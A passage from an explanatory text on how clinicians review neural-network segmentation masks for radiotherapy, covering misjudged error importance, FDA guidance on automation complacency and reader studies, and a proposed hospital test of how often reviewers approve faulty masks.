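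Reviewers may also see an error but misjudge its importance. Schanne and colleagues cite their group's earlier survey on brain tumours, in which evaluators often struggled to predict how a difference in outline would affect the radiation dose. They note that missing a whole node is a serious error, while small irregularities along an edge may have little effect on treatment. Reviewers could better judge which errors matter if they saw the planned dose alongside the mask.

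The FDA warns that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when people have little involvement in the process. For software that supports a doctor's reading of images, the FDA describes studies that compare doctors' performance with and without the software. These studies measure how well the doctor and software perform together, which matters more to the patient than the network's score alone.

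None of the studies above measured how often reviewers approve a mask that leaves out part of a visible lesion. A hospital could measure this with the faulty masks from its own acceptance test, which the network drew after the lesions had been faded. Reviewers would see these masks on the original scans, mixed with correct masks. If the network fails in 10% of cases and reviewers approve 30% of the faulty masks, about 3% of patients would have an uncorrected error. Reviewers should have no more time per scan than in routine work, since extra time could help them catch errors they would normally miss.
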